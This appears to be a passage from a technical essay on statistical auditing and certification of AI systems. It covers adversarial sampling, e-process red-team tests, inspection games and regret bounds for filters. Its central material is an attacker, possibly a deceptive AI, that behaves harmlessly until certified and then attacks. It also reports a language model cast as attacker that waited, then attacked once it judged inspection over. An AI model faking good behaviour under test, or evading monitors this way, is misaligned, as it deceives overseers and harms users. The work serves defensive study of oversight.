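Suppose, as before, that the monitor sends a random 5% of prompts to human reviewers, but the attacker now learns after each prompt whether the reviewers read it. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this as a game. In each round an opponent sends an item, the sampler keeps it with a fixed probability, and the opponent sees the result before choosing the next item. The sample is representative for a family of sets if every set in the family has a share of the sample within ε of its share of the whole stream.

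Let the items be suspicion scores between 0 and 1, and let the family contain every set of the form "all scores up to *t*". The opponent begins with 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the opponent moves to the range above and sends 0.75. If the sampler skips 0.75, the opponent moves below it and sends 0.625. If the sampler skips that as well, the next item is 0.5625. Each new score is higher than everything in the sample and lower than everything the sampler skipped. At the end, the sample is exactly the lowest scores in the stream, so the reviewers would read only the least suspicious 5% of prompts.

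Random sampling handles the threshold family easily when the stream is fixed in advance. The usual measure of a family's complexity is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of items that the family can divide in every possible way. This means that for every choice of items to include, some set in the family contains those items and none of the others. The threshold family has VC dimension 1 because it can include or exclude any single score, but it can't include the higher of two scores without the lower. A finite VC dimension is enough for a sample of fixed size to represent any fixed distribution.

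The Littlestone dimension uses a tree of questions about whether an item is in the set, where each answer determines the next question. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path of answers agrees with some set in the family. For thresholds on scores from 1 to 7, the first question can be about 4, the second about 2 or 6, and the third about an odd number, and the dimension is 3. With real numbers, the halving can continue forever, so the threshold family has infinite Littlestone dimension.

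Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, prove that this is the exact dividing line. A sample of bounded size can represent every stream an adaptive opponent produces if and only if the family's Littlestone dimension *d* is finite. A sample size of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

is then enough for the sample to be representative with probability 1 − δ, however long the stream. The same formula, with the VC dimension in place of *d*, applies to a fixed distribution.

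The halving attack needs scores with ever more digits, so an auditor can rule it out by choosing a finite family of sets in advance. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that for a family of *R* sets, a sample of 2(ln *R* + ln(2/δ))/ε² items is enough if it is kept by reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of fixed size as the stream arrives. An auditor who lists 10,000 categories of prompt and wants to estimate every category's share to within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) needs about 10,300 prompts. A million categories would need about 14,000. At that accuracy, a category with 3% of the traffic could still be missing from the sample, and most attacks are probably rarer than that.

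*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) proves the reservoir result with a martingale, a running quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. The opponent chooses the next item but cannot influence the random choice of whether the sampler keeps it. So for any one set in the family, the gap between sample and stream has an expected change of zero at each step, and it rarely grows large.

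### Betting against the system

A red team is in a similar position, since it chooses the prompt but not the system's reply. That makes it possible to test a claim with prompts chosen in any way at all. The tool is an e-process. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running sequence $E_1, E_2, \dots$ for which this holds at whatever time τ the tester decides to stop:

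$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le 1.$$

The decision to stop testing can depend on all the results so far. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains this with a bettor who starts with one unit of capital and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable to the bettor, and no choice of when to quit can make it favourable. Ending with a large amount of capital is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

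The error bound takes a few lines. Let τ be the first time the capital reaches 1/α, or some final time *T* if it hasn't done so by then. The capital is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever it has crossed that line, so

$$1\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\Pr\big[E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\le T\big].$$

The probability of ever crossing is therefore at most α, and since *T* can be arbitrarily large, the bound covers unlimited testing. This is Ville's inequality. A tester who rejects the hypothesis when the capital reaches 20 will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The real error rate is usually lower, partly because the capital shrinks on average when the bets are worse than fair, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows.

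Suppose a developer claims that its system refuses every harmful prompt at least 90% of the time. The red team bets as if the refusal rate were 60%. Each failure to refuse multiplies the team's capital by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Next prompt | Reply | Capital |
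|---|---|---|
| Request written in code | Refuses | 0.67 |
| Request inside a role-play | Helps | 2.67 |
| The same role-play, reworded | Helps | 10.67 |
| The role-play in another language | Refuses | 7.11 |
| The reworded version again | Helps | 28.44 |

The capital has passed 20 after five prompts, so the red team can stop and reject the claim, concluding that at least one prompt gets through more than 10% of the time. It chose four of the prompts in response to earlier replies and had no plan for when to stop. It could also have changed its bet before any prompt, but not after seeing the reply to that prompt.

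### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues extend this method from single prompts to groups of prompts, and also ask when an auditor can declare a pass. They assume a distribution of queries and define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction ε of it and whose average score is below a threshold *q*. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup, using all past results, and draws a case from it at random. The case's score then updates the bets on two opposed hypotheses:

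- The model's null hypothesis: every subgroup of size at least ε scores *q* or better.
- The auditor's null hypothesis: by case number *m*, the auditor will have settled on failing subgroups and will keep testing them.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis means a failure mode exists, while rejecting the auditor's means the system has passed this particular audit. Each test has an error rate of at most α, whatever rule the auditor uses to pick subgroups and decide when to stop. The bound also holds for the two tests together, because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

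A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before case *m*, the chance that a valid test rejects the auditor's hypothesis when it is false cannot exceed the error rate permitted when it is true, because until then an auditor who is about to find a failure mode looks exactly like one who never will. After that, each success multiplies the capital by at most 1/*q*. With *q* = 85%, the auditor needs at least 19 successes beyond the initial budget for the capital to reach 20. For a claim of 99.9%, the minimum is about 3,000, the same as for a clean run of random prompts.

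Both hypotheses are false when a failure mode exists but the auditor doesn't find it. The system then passes, and the pass is statistically correct, but it shows only that at some point after case *m* the auditor was testing a subgroup that met the standard. To draw a conclusion about the whole system, Zhou and colleagues need the auditor to be "asymptotically consistent", meaning that if any failing subgroup of size at least ε exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on failing subgroups. They prove that, for such an auditor, passing and having no failure modes become equivalent as *m* grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient value of *m*.

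Their experiments illustrate this asymmetry. The main one uses 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers, ε = 5%, *q* = 85%, *m* = 40 and a limit of 250 cases. In three versions of the simulated system, accuracy on chemistry questions was too low. An auditor who already knew this could reject the model's hypothesis in 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every answer to predict where accuracy was lowest. It needed more cases but did much better than auditors whose sampling plan was fixed beforehand, who often missed the weakness and passed the system.

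When the system had no weak subgroup, the tests did not report one. This was an easy check to pass, because the system in that version was at least 85% accurate on every question, so the bets were unfavourable whichever questions the auditor chose. A harder check would use a system that meets the standard on every subgroup of 5% but fails badly on a smaller group, with an auditor who picks individual questions from that group.

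Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its agreement fell below the 83% threshold in 11 of 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to sample most often from the categories where the model was least accurate (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). These were ordinary errors in broad categories, so no one had to search for them.

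### Are jailbreaks large enough to count?

A 5% subgroup is very large compared with the share of traffic that jailbreaks involve. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, 1,000 are dangerous, which is 0.1% of traffic. A system that granted every dangerous request but handled everything else well would still satisfy the model's hypothesis with *q* as high as 98%, because the dangerous requests would make up at most 2% of any 5% subgroup.

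More generally, suppose each prompt either always fails or never does, and failing prompts make up a fraction *f* of the distribution. The worst subgroup of size ε contains all of them, so its failure rate is *f*/ε. The model's hypothesis is then true exactly when

$$f\le \epsilon(1-q).$$

In this case the guarantee for every subgroup is no stronger than a limit on the average failure rate. With the main experiment's settings, that limit is 0.75%. To detect a jailbreak that accounts for one prompt in a million, with *q* = 85%, the auditor would have to set ε below about one in 150,000. The theory allows this, but an auditor who samples at random would need over 150,000 draws on average to see one case from a subgroup of that size. A skilled red team may find one much sooner, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much sooner.

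The certifier can instead define the distribution over attacks, for example by drawing from a catalogue of known jailbreak styles. A style that makes up 5% of the catalogue is then large enough to count, so a pass by a strong auditor is evidence about attacks of that style. Styles missing from the catalogue have no weight. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when auditors generate their own test cases, a failure they find may belong to a subgroup smaller than ε in real use, and a pass applies only to the generator's version of the target population.

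The certifier doesn't need a subgroup size to prove that a system is vulnerable. The five-prompt bet tested a claim about every prompt individually, so it would have been valid however rare the role-play was. But the certifier can't pass a system on that claim, because after any finite number of refusals, the one prompt that works may still be untried.

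## What a certificate says about behaviour after it is issued

Singh calculates how much harm an attacker can do by keeping a working jailbreak back until the certificate is out.

The certifier inspects a series of trials in order, each a single task or episode, and records after each one whether a bad event occurred. A bad event has probability $p_{\text{clean}}$ per trial when there is no attack, and this probability rises to *v* during an attack. The certifier may issue a certificate at some point in the series.

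### The premises

Singh assumes that the certificate is observable and irrevocable. The attacker learns of it before making the next move, and nothing that happens later, even if recorded, can reverse it. Observability is usually a safe assumption, because a company can hardly hide that it has released a product.

Until the certificate is issued, the attacker must be able to give everything the certifier sees the same joint distribution as it would have without an attacker. Matching the average failure rate is not enough, since a certifier might notice a change in the order or timing of events. An outsider with a jailbreak meets this condition by not sending the jailbreak. An AI model that wants to deceive its testers has a harder task, because it must recognise the test and then behave like a harmless model in every respect that the testers can observe. Neither attacker needs to know the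 certifier's test statistic or secret random choices.

The attacker also keeps access after certification and can still cause events with probability *v* per trial. In Singh's model, the attacker may be an outside program that can alter what an AI agent reads, so the argument does not require the agent itself to be deceptive.

### The coupling argument

Let $S_0$ be the trial at which the certifier would certify an unattacked system. The attacker plans to do nothing until the certifier issues the certificate, and then to attack on every trial.

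To see what this achieves, imagine two copies of the system, one that nobody attacks and one with the waiting attacker. Up to certification, both copies produce observations with the same distribution, so we can let them produce the very same observations. We can also give the certifier the same coin flips in both cases. The certifier then makes identical decisions and certifies both copies at trial $S_0$. From the next trial on, the attacked copy has an event with probability *v* each time. Over *n* trials in total, the expected number of events after certification is

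$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[(n-S_0)_+\big],$$

where $(x)_+$ means *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. The best possible attacker does at least this well.

The proof holds however the certifier picks test cases or weighs results, so it covers adaptive red teams, secret random sampling and e-processes.

By this formula, earlier certificates allow more events. With *n* = 40 and *v* = 0.9, a certifier who always finishes at trial 3 allows 33.3 events, and one who finishes at trial 30 allows 9. One who finishes at trial 40 allows none, but only because the count stops there, and a certificate normally permits use beyond that point.

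Suppose it permits *H* further uninspected trials, and that the certifier passes an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ. Singh compares the attacked system with an unattacked one that has the same history up to certification. Each later trial adds $v-p_{\text{clean}}$ events on average, so

$$\text{expected excess}=H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})\,\Pr[S_0\le n]\;\ge\;H\,(v-p_{\text{clean}})(1-\gamma).$$

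With *H* = 40, *v* = 0.9, $p_{\text{clean}}$ = 0.225 and γ = 0.05, the excess is 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 25.7 events. Without an attack, those 40 trials would produce nine events on average. The excess grows in proportion to *H*, so 10,000 trials would produce more than 6,400 extra events.

### Why a stricter test does not help

This bound depends on the test only through how often it passes an unattacked system. Making the test more demanding does not change the bound if unattacked systems still pass 95% of the time.

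Singh's main robot trials used a very lenient test, meant for diagnosis and not as a safety standard. The test compares a reference event rate of 0.225 with an excluded rate of 0.88, and certifies when the evidence against the excluded rate reaches 160 to 1. Each trial without an event multiplies the evidence by 0.775/0.12, about 6.5, so three such trials in a row are enough to certify. Singh shows that a much stricter test, which excludes a rate only one percentage point above a reference rate of 0.45, takes at least 22,900 trials on average, compared with the 40 in the experiment. An attacker who can wait for three trials can also wait for 22,900, and the strict test gives the same bound on later excess as a lenient test with the same pass rate.

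A certifier can reduce the excess by failing more unattacked systems. One who never certifies anything allows no harm after certification, but then nobody can use the system. Singh therefore compares tests only at a fixed pass rate for unattacked systems.

This is consistent with the test's error guarantee. By Ville's inequality, the lenient test certifies with probability at most 1/160 if the chance of an event is at least 0.88 on every trial of the assessment. The waiting attacker never meets that condition, because it keeps the event rate at $p_{\text{clean}}$ until the certificate is issued. The certificate is correct about the assessed trials, but it is a mistake to apply it to later ones.

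For a test of this kind, Singh also proves that the attacker's best strategy is to wait until the certificate is issued, if an attack on one trial has no effect on the next and attacks are unlimited. Attacking during the assessment can only add events to the record, which delays or prevents the certificate. After it is issued, no strategy produces more events than attacking on every trial.

### Trials with AI agents

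To measure the effect of an attack after certification, Singh used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out simulated office and banking tasks. Singh ran 48 assessments without attacks, and all of them ended in a certificate. Singh then continued each one twice with the same four banking tasks and chose at random which continuation to attack. Violations occurred in 96 of the 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. One unattacked task timed out. If it counts as a violation, the attacked continuations had violations in 1.98 more of the four tasks on average (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

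This is good evidence that an attack can still work on a certified agent. It is weaker evidence about attackers who hide, because the attack was simply switched off during the assessment. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and old by current standards.

In a simulation of two robots working together, a program that waited for the certificate before attacking caused events in 34 of the 36 usable trials that followed. An event meant that the planned paths brought the robots too close together, not that they collided. Singh also gave language models the attacker's role, along with the test's rules but no strategy. In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna held back for two blocks of eight episodes, then attacked in every episode of the remaining three blocks, reasoning that inspection must have ended. The models sometimes miscounted or forgot that the certificate had already been issued, and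 Claude Fable 5.1 refused the role.

### What a certifier gains when a premise fails

Hiding the certificate helps somewhat. In another AgentDojo experiment, an attacking language model saw neither the certificate nor the test results. Before each task it received a noisy signal that read "review" 80% of the time during assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the probability that certification had passed at 7% before it had and 74% afterwards. When the signal was a coin flip, the averages were 14% and 49%.

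Eight uninspected tasks followed certification. The attacker caused 2.07 violations per run with the noisy signal and 1.41 with the coin flip, and could have caused about four with perfect information. Secrecy therefore prevented roughly half to two-thirds of the harm, partly because attacks that came too early delayed or prevented the certificate. It is less certain that the noisy signal helped the attacker more than the coin flip did. Some tasks had no usable outcome, and counting them all against that hypothesis shrinks the difference to 0.28 violations, which could be zero.

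Surprise tests can catch an attacker who has to act during the test period, but not one who can wait until testing ends. If the certifier runs *K* tests at random times in a period of length *T*, they all miss an attack of length *a* with probability $(1-a/T)^K$. Twenty tests over 100 days miss a ten-day attack 12% of the time. Spreading them over 200 days raises this to 36%, so a longer test period makes detection less likely unless the number of tests grows with it.

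An expiry date alone doesn't reduce the total number of extra events a certifier allows if the attacker can predict the renewal tests. If the certificate in the earlier example expired after 10 trials instead of 40, each certificate would allow 6.4 extra events. But the attacker could behave well during each renewal test, and four certificates would then allow 25.7 extra events in total, as many as the original. Renewal helps if the certifier also examines what happened between the tests, or if the attacker can't tell when a test is under way.

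Restricting access has a more direct effect. If limits on what the agent can read or do cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, the excess over 40 trials falls from 25.7 events to 2.9. A red team has the same kind of effect if it finds the attacker's jailbreak before release and the developer fixes it. Both measures reduce the excess by lowering *v*, independently of the certificate's statistics.

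### Inspection games

Game theorists studied limited inspections long before anyone tested AI systems. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed period or series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the same problem as a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler, who learns of each inspection as it happens and so can act freely after the last one.

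A small example shows why timing matters. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the other side plans a single violation. The inspector loses 1 if the violation goes undetected and gains 1 if it is detected, which ends the game. If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the other side can wait and violate safely in the second. Under the formula derived in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. An immediate violation then gives the inspector 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. Waiting also gives −1/3, because the inspection has already been used by the second period a third of the time. Sometimes saving the inspection therefore reduces the expected loss from 1 to 1/3.

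An inspector can do better still by publicly committing to a random schedule, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In von Stengel's version of the game, the other side then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain, but can violate in every period after the last one. A certifier who spends the whole testing budget before release therefore leaves the attacker free to violate from the first day of use. Singh builds on this literature and adds the expected number of events when the decision to stop inspecting depends on statistical evidence.

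In these games, an inspector with enough inspections for every period does not risk missing a violation. The equivalent for an AI system is continuous monitoring, but some events happen without an attack, so the first event doesn't prove that there was one.

### Permission that the certifier can revoke

Singh's positive result concerns a monitor that keeps recording events after release and can stop the system permanently. The certifier names a reference rate $p_0$ that is at least as high as $p_{\text{clean}}$. The monitor follows *H* imaginary bettors, each betting that the true event rate is a different value *r*, with the values evenly spaced between $p_0$ and 1. As in the red team's five-prompt bet, an event multiplies a bettor's capital by $r/p_0$ and an event-free trial multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-p_0)$. The monitor stops the system when the bettors' average capital reaches 1/α.

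If nobody attacks and the chance of an event never exceeds $p_0$, Ville's inequality limits the probability of any false alarm during the *H* trials to α.

Now suppose there have been *K* events in *t* trials and no alarm. The average capital is below 1/α, so no single bettor can have more than *H*/α. One of them bet on a rate close to the observed rate $x=K/t$. The logarithm of that bettor's capital is close to *t* times

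$$\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,p_0)=x\ln\frac{x}{p_0}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p_0},$$

which measures how far the observed rate is from the reference rate. By Pinsker's inequality this quantity is at least $2(x-p_0)^2$. If *x* is above $p_0$, it follows that

$$2t\,(x-p_0)^2<\ln\frac{H}{\alpha}+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0},$$

where ε allows for the gap between the observed rate and the nearest bettor's. (Singh treats rates very close to $p_0$ or to 1 separately.) Solving for the number of events, and adding one for the event that sets off the alarm, gives a limit for any *H* of 8 or more:

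$$\text{events}-p_0\times\text{trials run}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 H\Big(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha}+\epsilon\Big)}+1.$$

This limit involves no probabilities, because any sequence of outcomes with more events would have set off the alarm earlier. An attacker who knows the rule and watches the bettors' capital can get close to the limit but can't exceed it.

The table uses $p_0$ = 0.225 and α = 0.05. The last column gives the expected excess under an irrevocable certificate, with *v* = 0.9, γ = 0.05 and $p_{\text{clean}}$ equal to $p_0$.

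| Trials | Most events above the reference rate | Per trial | Excess if irrevocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 0.216 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 257 | 0.026 | 6,413 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,974 | 0.003 | 641,250 |

The number of excess events grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, even though their rate falls towards zero. For some harms, even 22 excess events would be far too many.

The true worst case is somewhat better than the formula gives. For 100 trials with *v* = 0.88, Singh computed the best possible attack exactly and found an excess of 13.7 events. Against a monitor with a single bettor, betting on a rate of 0.88, the best attack produces an excess of 35.2. If the event rate is a constant 0.5, that bettor's capital typically shrinks by about a fifth per trial, so the attacker can usually continue to the end. Using bettors that cover a whole range of rates closes this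 gap.

### Limits of the monitored guarantee

The square-root limit applies to events above the reference rate $p_0$, which may differ from the true unattacked rate. If $p_0$ is set too high, the attacker can also cause extra events at a rate equal to the difference. In Singh's robot simulation, the reference rate of 0.225 came from 9 events in 40 trials, but a later unattacked series had only 6 in 39. If the second figure is right, the difference allows about 700 extra events over 10,000 trials, well above the 257 in the table. If $p_0$ is set too low, the limit on false alarms no longer holds. A developer therefore needs a precise estimate of how often the system fails when nobody is attacking it.

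The monitor also has to detect each event. In the banking tasks, a program could do this by checking the final state of the bank accounts. With jailbreaks, the monitor may misclassify a dangerous answer as harmless and so fail to count it. If the monitor runs separately for each user account, a banned attacker can open a new account and start with a fresh allowance.

Singh tested the monitor on the AgentDojo banking tasks, in 48 matched sets of runs with up to 24 tasks each. The attacker was a language model that knew the monitor's rule and saw its current statistic before each task. The reference rate was 0.05. The table gives averages per run.

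| Monitor | Runs stopped | Tasks carried out | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| Single bettor | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| Range of bettors | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |

Neither monitor raised an alarm in the 48 runs without an attack. With the range of bettors, violations fell by 68%, but the agent carried out only half of its tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks it carried out would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for most of the reduction. The rest came from the attacker's caution, since it attacked on 68% of tasks instead of 99%. Per task carried out, the single-bettor monitor allowed slightly fewer violations than the range of bettors (0.28 against 0.31).

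The theorem explains little of this result, because for 24 tasks and a reference rate of 0.05 it allows up to 13.6 violations, more than the average with no monitor. A better attacker could also have done more damage. Singh calculates that the best strategy against the range of bettors would have produced 5.62 violations per run, assuming that half of all attacks succeed.

Permanent revocation also lets the attacker get the system shut down. At these settings, violations on the first two tasks are enough to end a run permanently. For a company whose customers depend on the service, a shutdown could be worse than the violations.

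A milder response is to restrict the system as the risk changes. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that tries to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, but limits how far it departs from safe play according to a loss bound that it keeps recalculating. One test opponent faked a weakness, then attacked the agent once it tried to exploit that weakness. The agent lost at most 0.009 units per hand overall with the limit, and lost 1.25 without it. It could set this limit because the rules of the game let it calculate its worst possible loss. The developer of a language model has no comparable way to calculate the most harm that the model's next answer could do.

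## What a regret bound promises when the attacker responds

A developer can change a system's defences during an attack instead of shutting it down. Guarantees from a fixed sample don't cover this, because each change can affect which inputs arrive next. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a program whose predictions of network congestion become wrong when operators reroute traffic in response. Online learning theory assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. It bounds regret, which is the defender's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice on the same inputs.

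Suppose a developer has *N* filters and faces *T* attacks. Twenty filters that each wrongly block a different 2% of harmless prompts would together block 40% of them, so the developer runs only one filter on each prompt and tries the others on a saved copy afterwards. Let $\ell_{t,i}$ be 1 if attack *t* gets past filter *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_{t,i}$ be the probability that the developer uses filter *i* on that attack. The regret is

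$$R_T=L-L^*,\qquad\text{where}\quad L=\sum_{t,i}p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}\quad\text{and}\quad L^*=\min_i\sum_t\ell_{t,i}.$$

Here $L$ is the expected number of breaches, and $L^*$ is the number that the best single filter would have allowed. Researchers call the difference between them external regret when they need to distinguish it from other kinds of regret.

### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also known as Hedge, starts by giving every filter a weight of 1. After each attack, it multiplies the weight of every filter that the attack would have got past by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small positive number. It then draws the next filter at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, then

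$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

The result comes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, and *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) restates it in nearly the same form.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t$, which starts at *N*. The best filter's own weight ends at $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so $W_T$ is at least that large. Each attack also shrinks the sum:

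$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}\le\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}+\frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big).$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard fact about bounded random variables that *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) also uses. Multiplying the inequalities for all *T* attacks shows that $W_T$ is at most $N\exp(-\eta L+T\eta^2/8)$. Since it is also at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, taking logarithms gives

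$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{T\eta}{8}.$$

The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal. A developer who doesn't know *T* in advance can let η shrink over time, which raises the bound to $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker picks attacks, so it works for any table of zeros and ones, including one that the attacker fills in row by row after watching the developer. But *L* is the expected number of breaches only if the attacker commits to each attack before the developer draws the filter for it. The attacker may know the algorithm, the current weights and every past draw, but not the current draw.

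An attacker who does see the current draw can send a prompt that beats only that filter, so every attack gets through. With 20 filters and 100,000 attacks, at least one filter is drawn no more than 5,000 times. Used every time, that filter would have let through at most 5,000 of the same prompts, so the regret is at least 95,000. A developer who picks filters by a deterministic rule has the same problem, because the attacker can work out the next choice.

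If the draws stay hidden, then for *N* = 20 and *T* = 100,000 the expected number of breaches is at most about 387 more than the best single filter would have allowed. The actual number can be higher by chance, but a standard martingale inequality shows that, with 95% probability, it exceeds the best filter's by no more than 774.

### When even the best filter is poor

These 387 extra breaches are less than 0.4% of the attacks. But if the best filter would have let 30,000 attacks through, the guarantee allows 30,387 breaches. If an attacker always uses a jailbreak that beats all 20 filters, every attack gets through and the regret is zero.

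One answer is to add more filters. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of *N*, going from 20 filters to 20,000 raises it only from 387 to 704. But more filters help only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose no attack gets past more than 3 of the 20. The filters' breach counts then add up to at most 300,000, so the best filter allows at most 15,000 breaches, and the developer's expected total is at most 15,387. In this case the regret bound leads to a limit on the expected total number of breaches. But the developer would have to know that the limit of three also holds for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

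The developer could also add a filter that blocks everything. The best filter would then allow no breaches, and the algorithm would soon block almost every prompt. To prevent this, the developer has to make the loss penalize blocking harmless prompts. If a breach adds 1 to the loss and a wrongly blocked harmless prompt adds 0.01, a regret of 387 could mean 387 extra breaches or 38,700 extra refusals.

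### A different filter would have attracted different attacks

External regret compares the developer's losses with those of a single filter facing the same attacks, but an attacker who responds to the defence would have sent that filter different attacks.

For example, suppose a developer has two filters, one that refuses silently and one that explains each refusal. The explaining filter is better at stopping any given attack, but its explanations help the attacker improve the next one.

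| Filter used on the previous prompt | Chance of getting past the silent filter | Chance of getting past the explaining filter |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 20% | 10% |
| Explaining | 60% | 50% |

The explaining filter does 10 percentage points better on the current prompt, regardless of what happened on the previous one. Each use of the silent filter therefore adds 0.1 to the external regret. The bound for two filters and 100,000 attacks is 186, so multiplicative weights uses the silent filter at most about 1,860 times on average. More than 49,000 attacks then get through, compared with about 20,000 if the developer had always used the silent filter.

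Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that takes the attacker's reactions into account. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round *t* if the defender has made the choices $x_1$ to $x_t$, and let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the choices actually made. The policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

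The second term is the loss from using choice *y* from the start, including losses from any attacks *y* would have provoked. In the example, always using the silent filter has almost no policy regret but an external regret of about 10,000, and no strategy does well on both measures. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts can occur. It also proves that they disappear if both sides use no-regret algorithms that react only gradually to recent events, though an attacker need not use one.

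A defender can even keep its external regret low by making the alternatives look bad. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds a choice that leads the opponent to make every option equally terrible. The algorithm then repeats that choice forever, so its external regret stops growing.

They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret small against every adaptive opponent. Suppose the developer draws its first filter uniformly at random from 20, and the attacker has picked filter 7 in advance. If the developer draws filter 7, all later attacks get through whatever filter the developer uses, and otherwise none do. The expected number of breaches in 100,000 rounds is about 5,000, while always using any other filter would have led to none. The external regret is still zero, because all the filters do equally well from the second round on. In practice, the first filter's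 replies might leak something permanently useful to an attacker, and the developer can't know this beforehand.

### Attackers who forget

Arora, Dekel and Tewari can limit policy regret if the attacker's response depends only on the current choice and the last *m* choices. Their repair is to keep each choice for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the attacker responds as if the defender had never used anything else. The learning algorithm receives the average loss of each batch and treats it as a single round. If its external regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret is at most

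$$\tau R\Big(\frac{T}{\tau}\Big)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The middle term accounts for the *m* rounds in each batch when the attacker is still reacting to an earlier choice, and the last term accounts for an unfinished final batch.

The developer can no longer find out how the other filters would have performed by running them on saved prompts, because the attacker wrote those prompts in response to the filter in use. The algorithm has to learn only from losses the developer actually suffered. EXP3, a variant of multiplicative weights, does this with a regret of at most $\sqrt{7JN\ln N}$. For the silent and explaining filters, batches of 35 prompts give a policy regret of at most about 8,700. The developer then expects no more than about 28,700 breaches, compared with over 49,000 under ordinary multiplicative weights.

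The guarantee weakens quickly with more filters or a longer attacker memory. For 20 filters and 100,000 attacks, the best batch size gives a bound of about 65,700 if the attacker remembers 10 prompts. If the attacker remembers 100, the bound exceeds the number of attacks and so guarantees nothing. For a fixed memory, the policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, and a later lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

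A fixed filter can also be a poor standard of comparison. In the earlier example of one filter for code and another for role-play, an adaptive attacker gets nearly every prompt through if the developer always uses the same filter, but only half of them if the developer flips a coin to choose the filter for each prompt. A developer could therefore have no policy regret and still have about twice as many breaches as necessary.

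*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses a stronger comparison. It compares the learner with the best policy in a given set, which may include policies that randomize and react to earlier events. The game runs in episodes, and each side sees only part of the situation. The learner keeps a set of models of the game and the attacker that fit the data so far. It follows the policy with the best result under any of these models, and replaces it when the data contradict the model or a time limit runs out. The policy regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

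The faster rate depends on stronger assumptions. The attacker must follow the same reaction rule throughout, and that rule must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the learner's policy produces only a small change in the attacker's response. An attacker who switches to a new jailbreak as soon as a filter becomes slightly stricter violates the smoothness condition. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state of the game.

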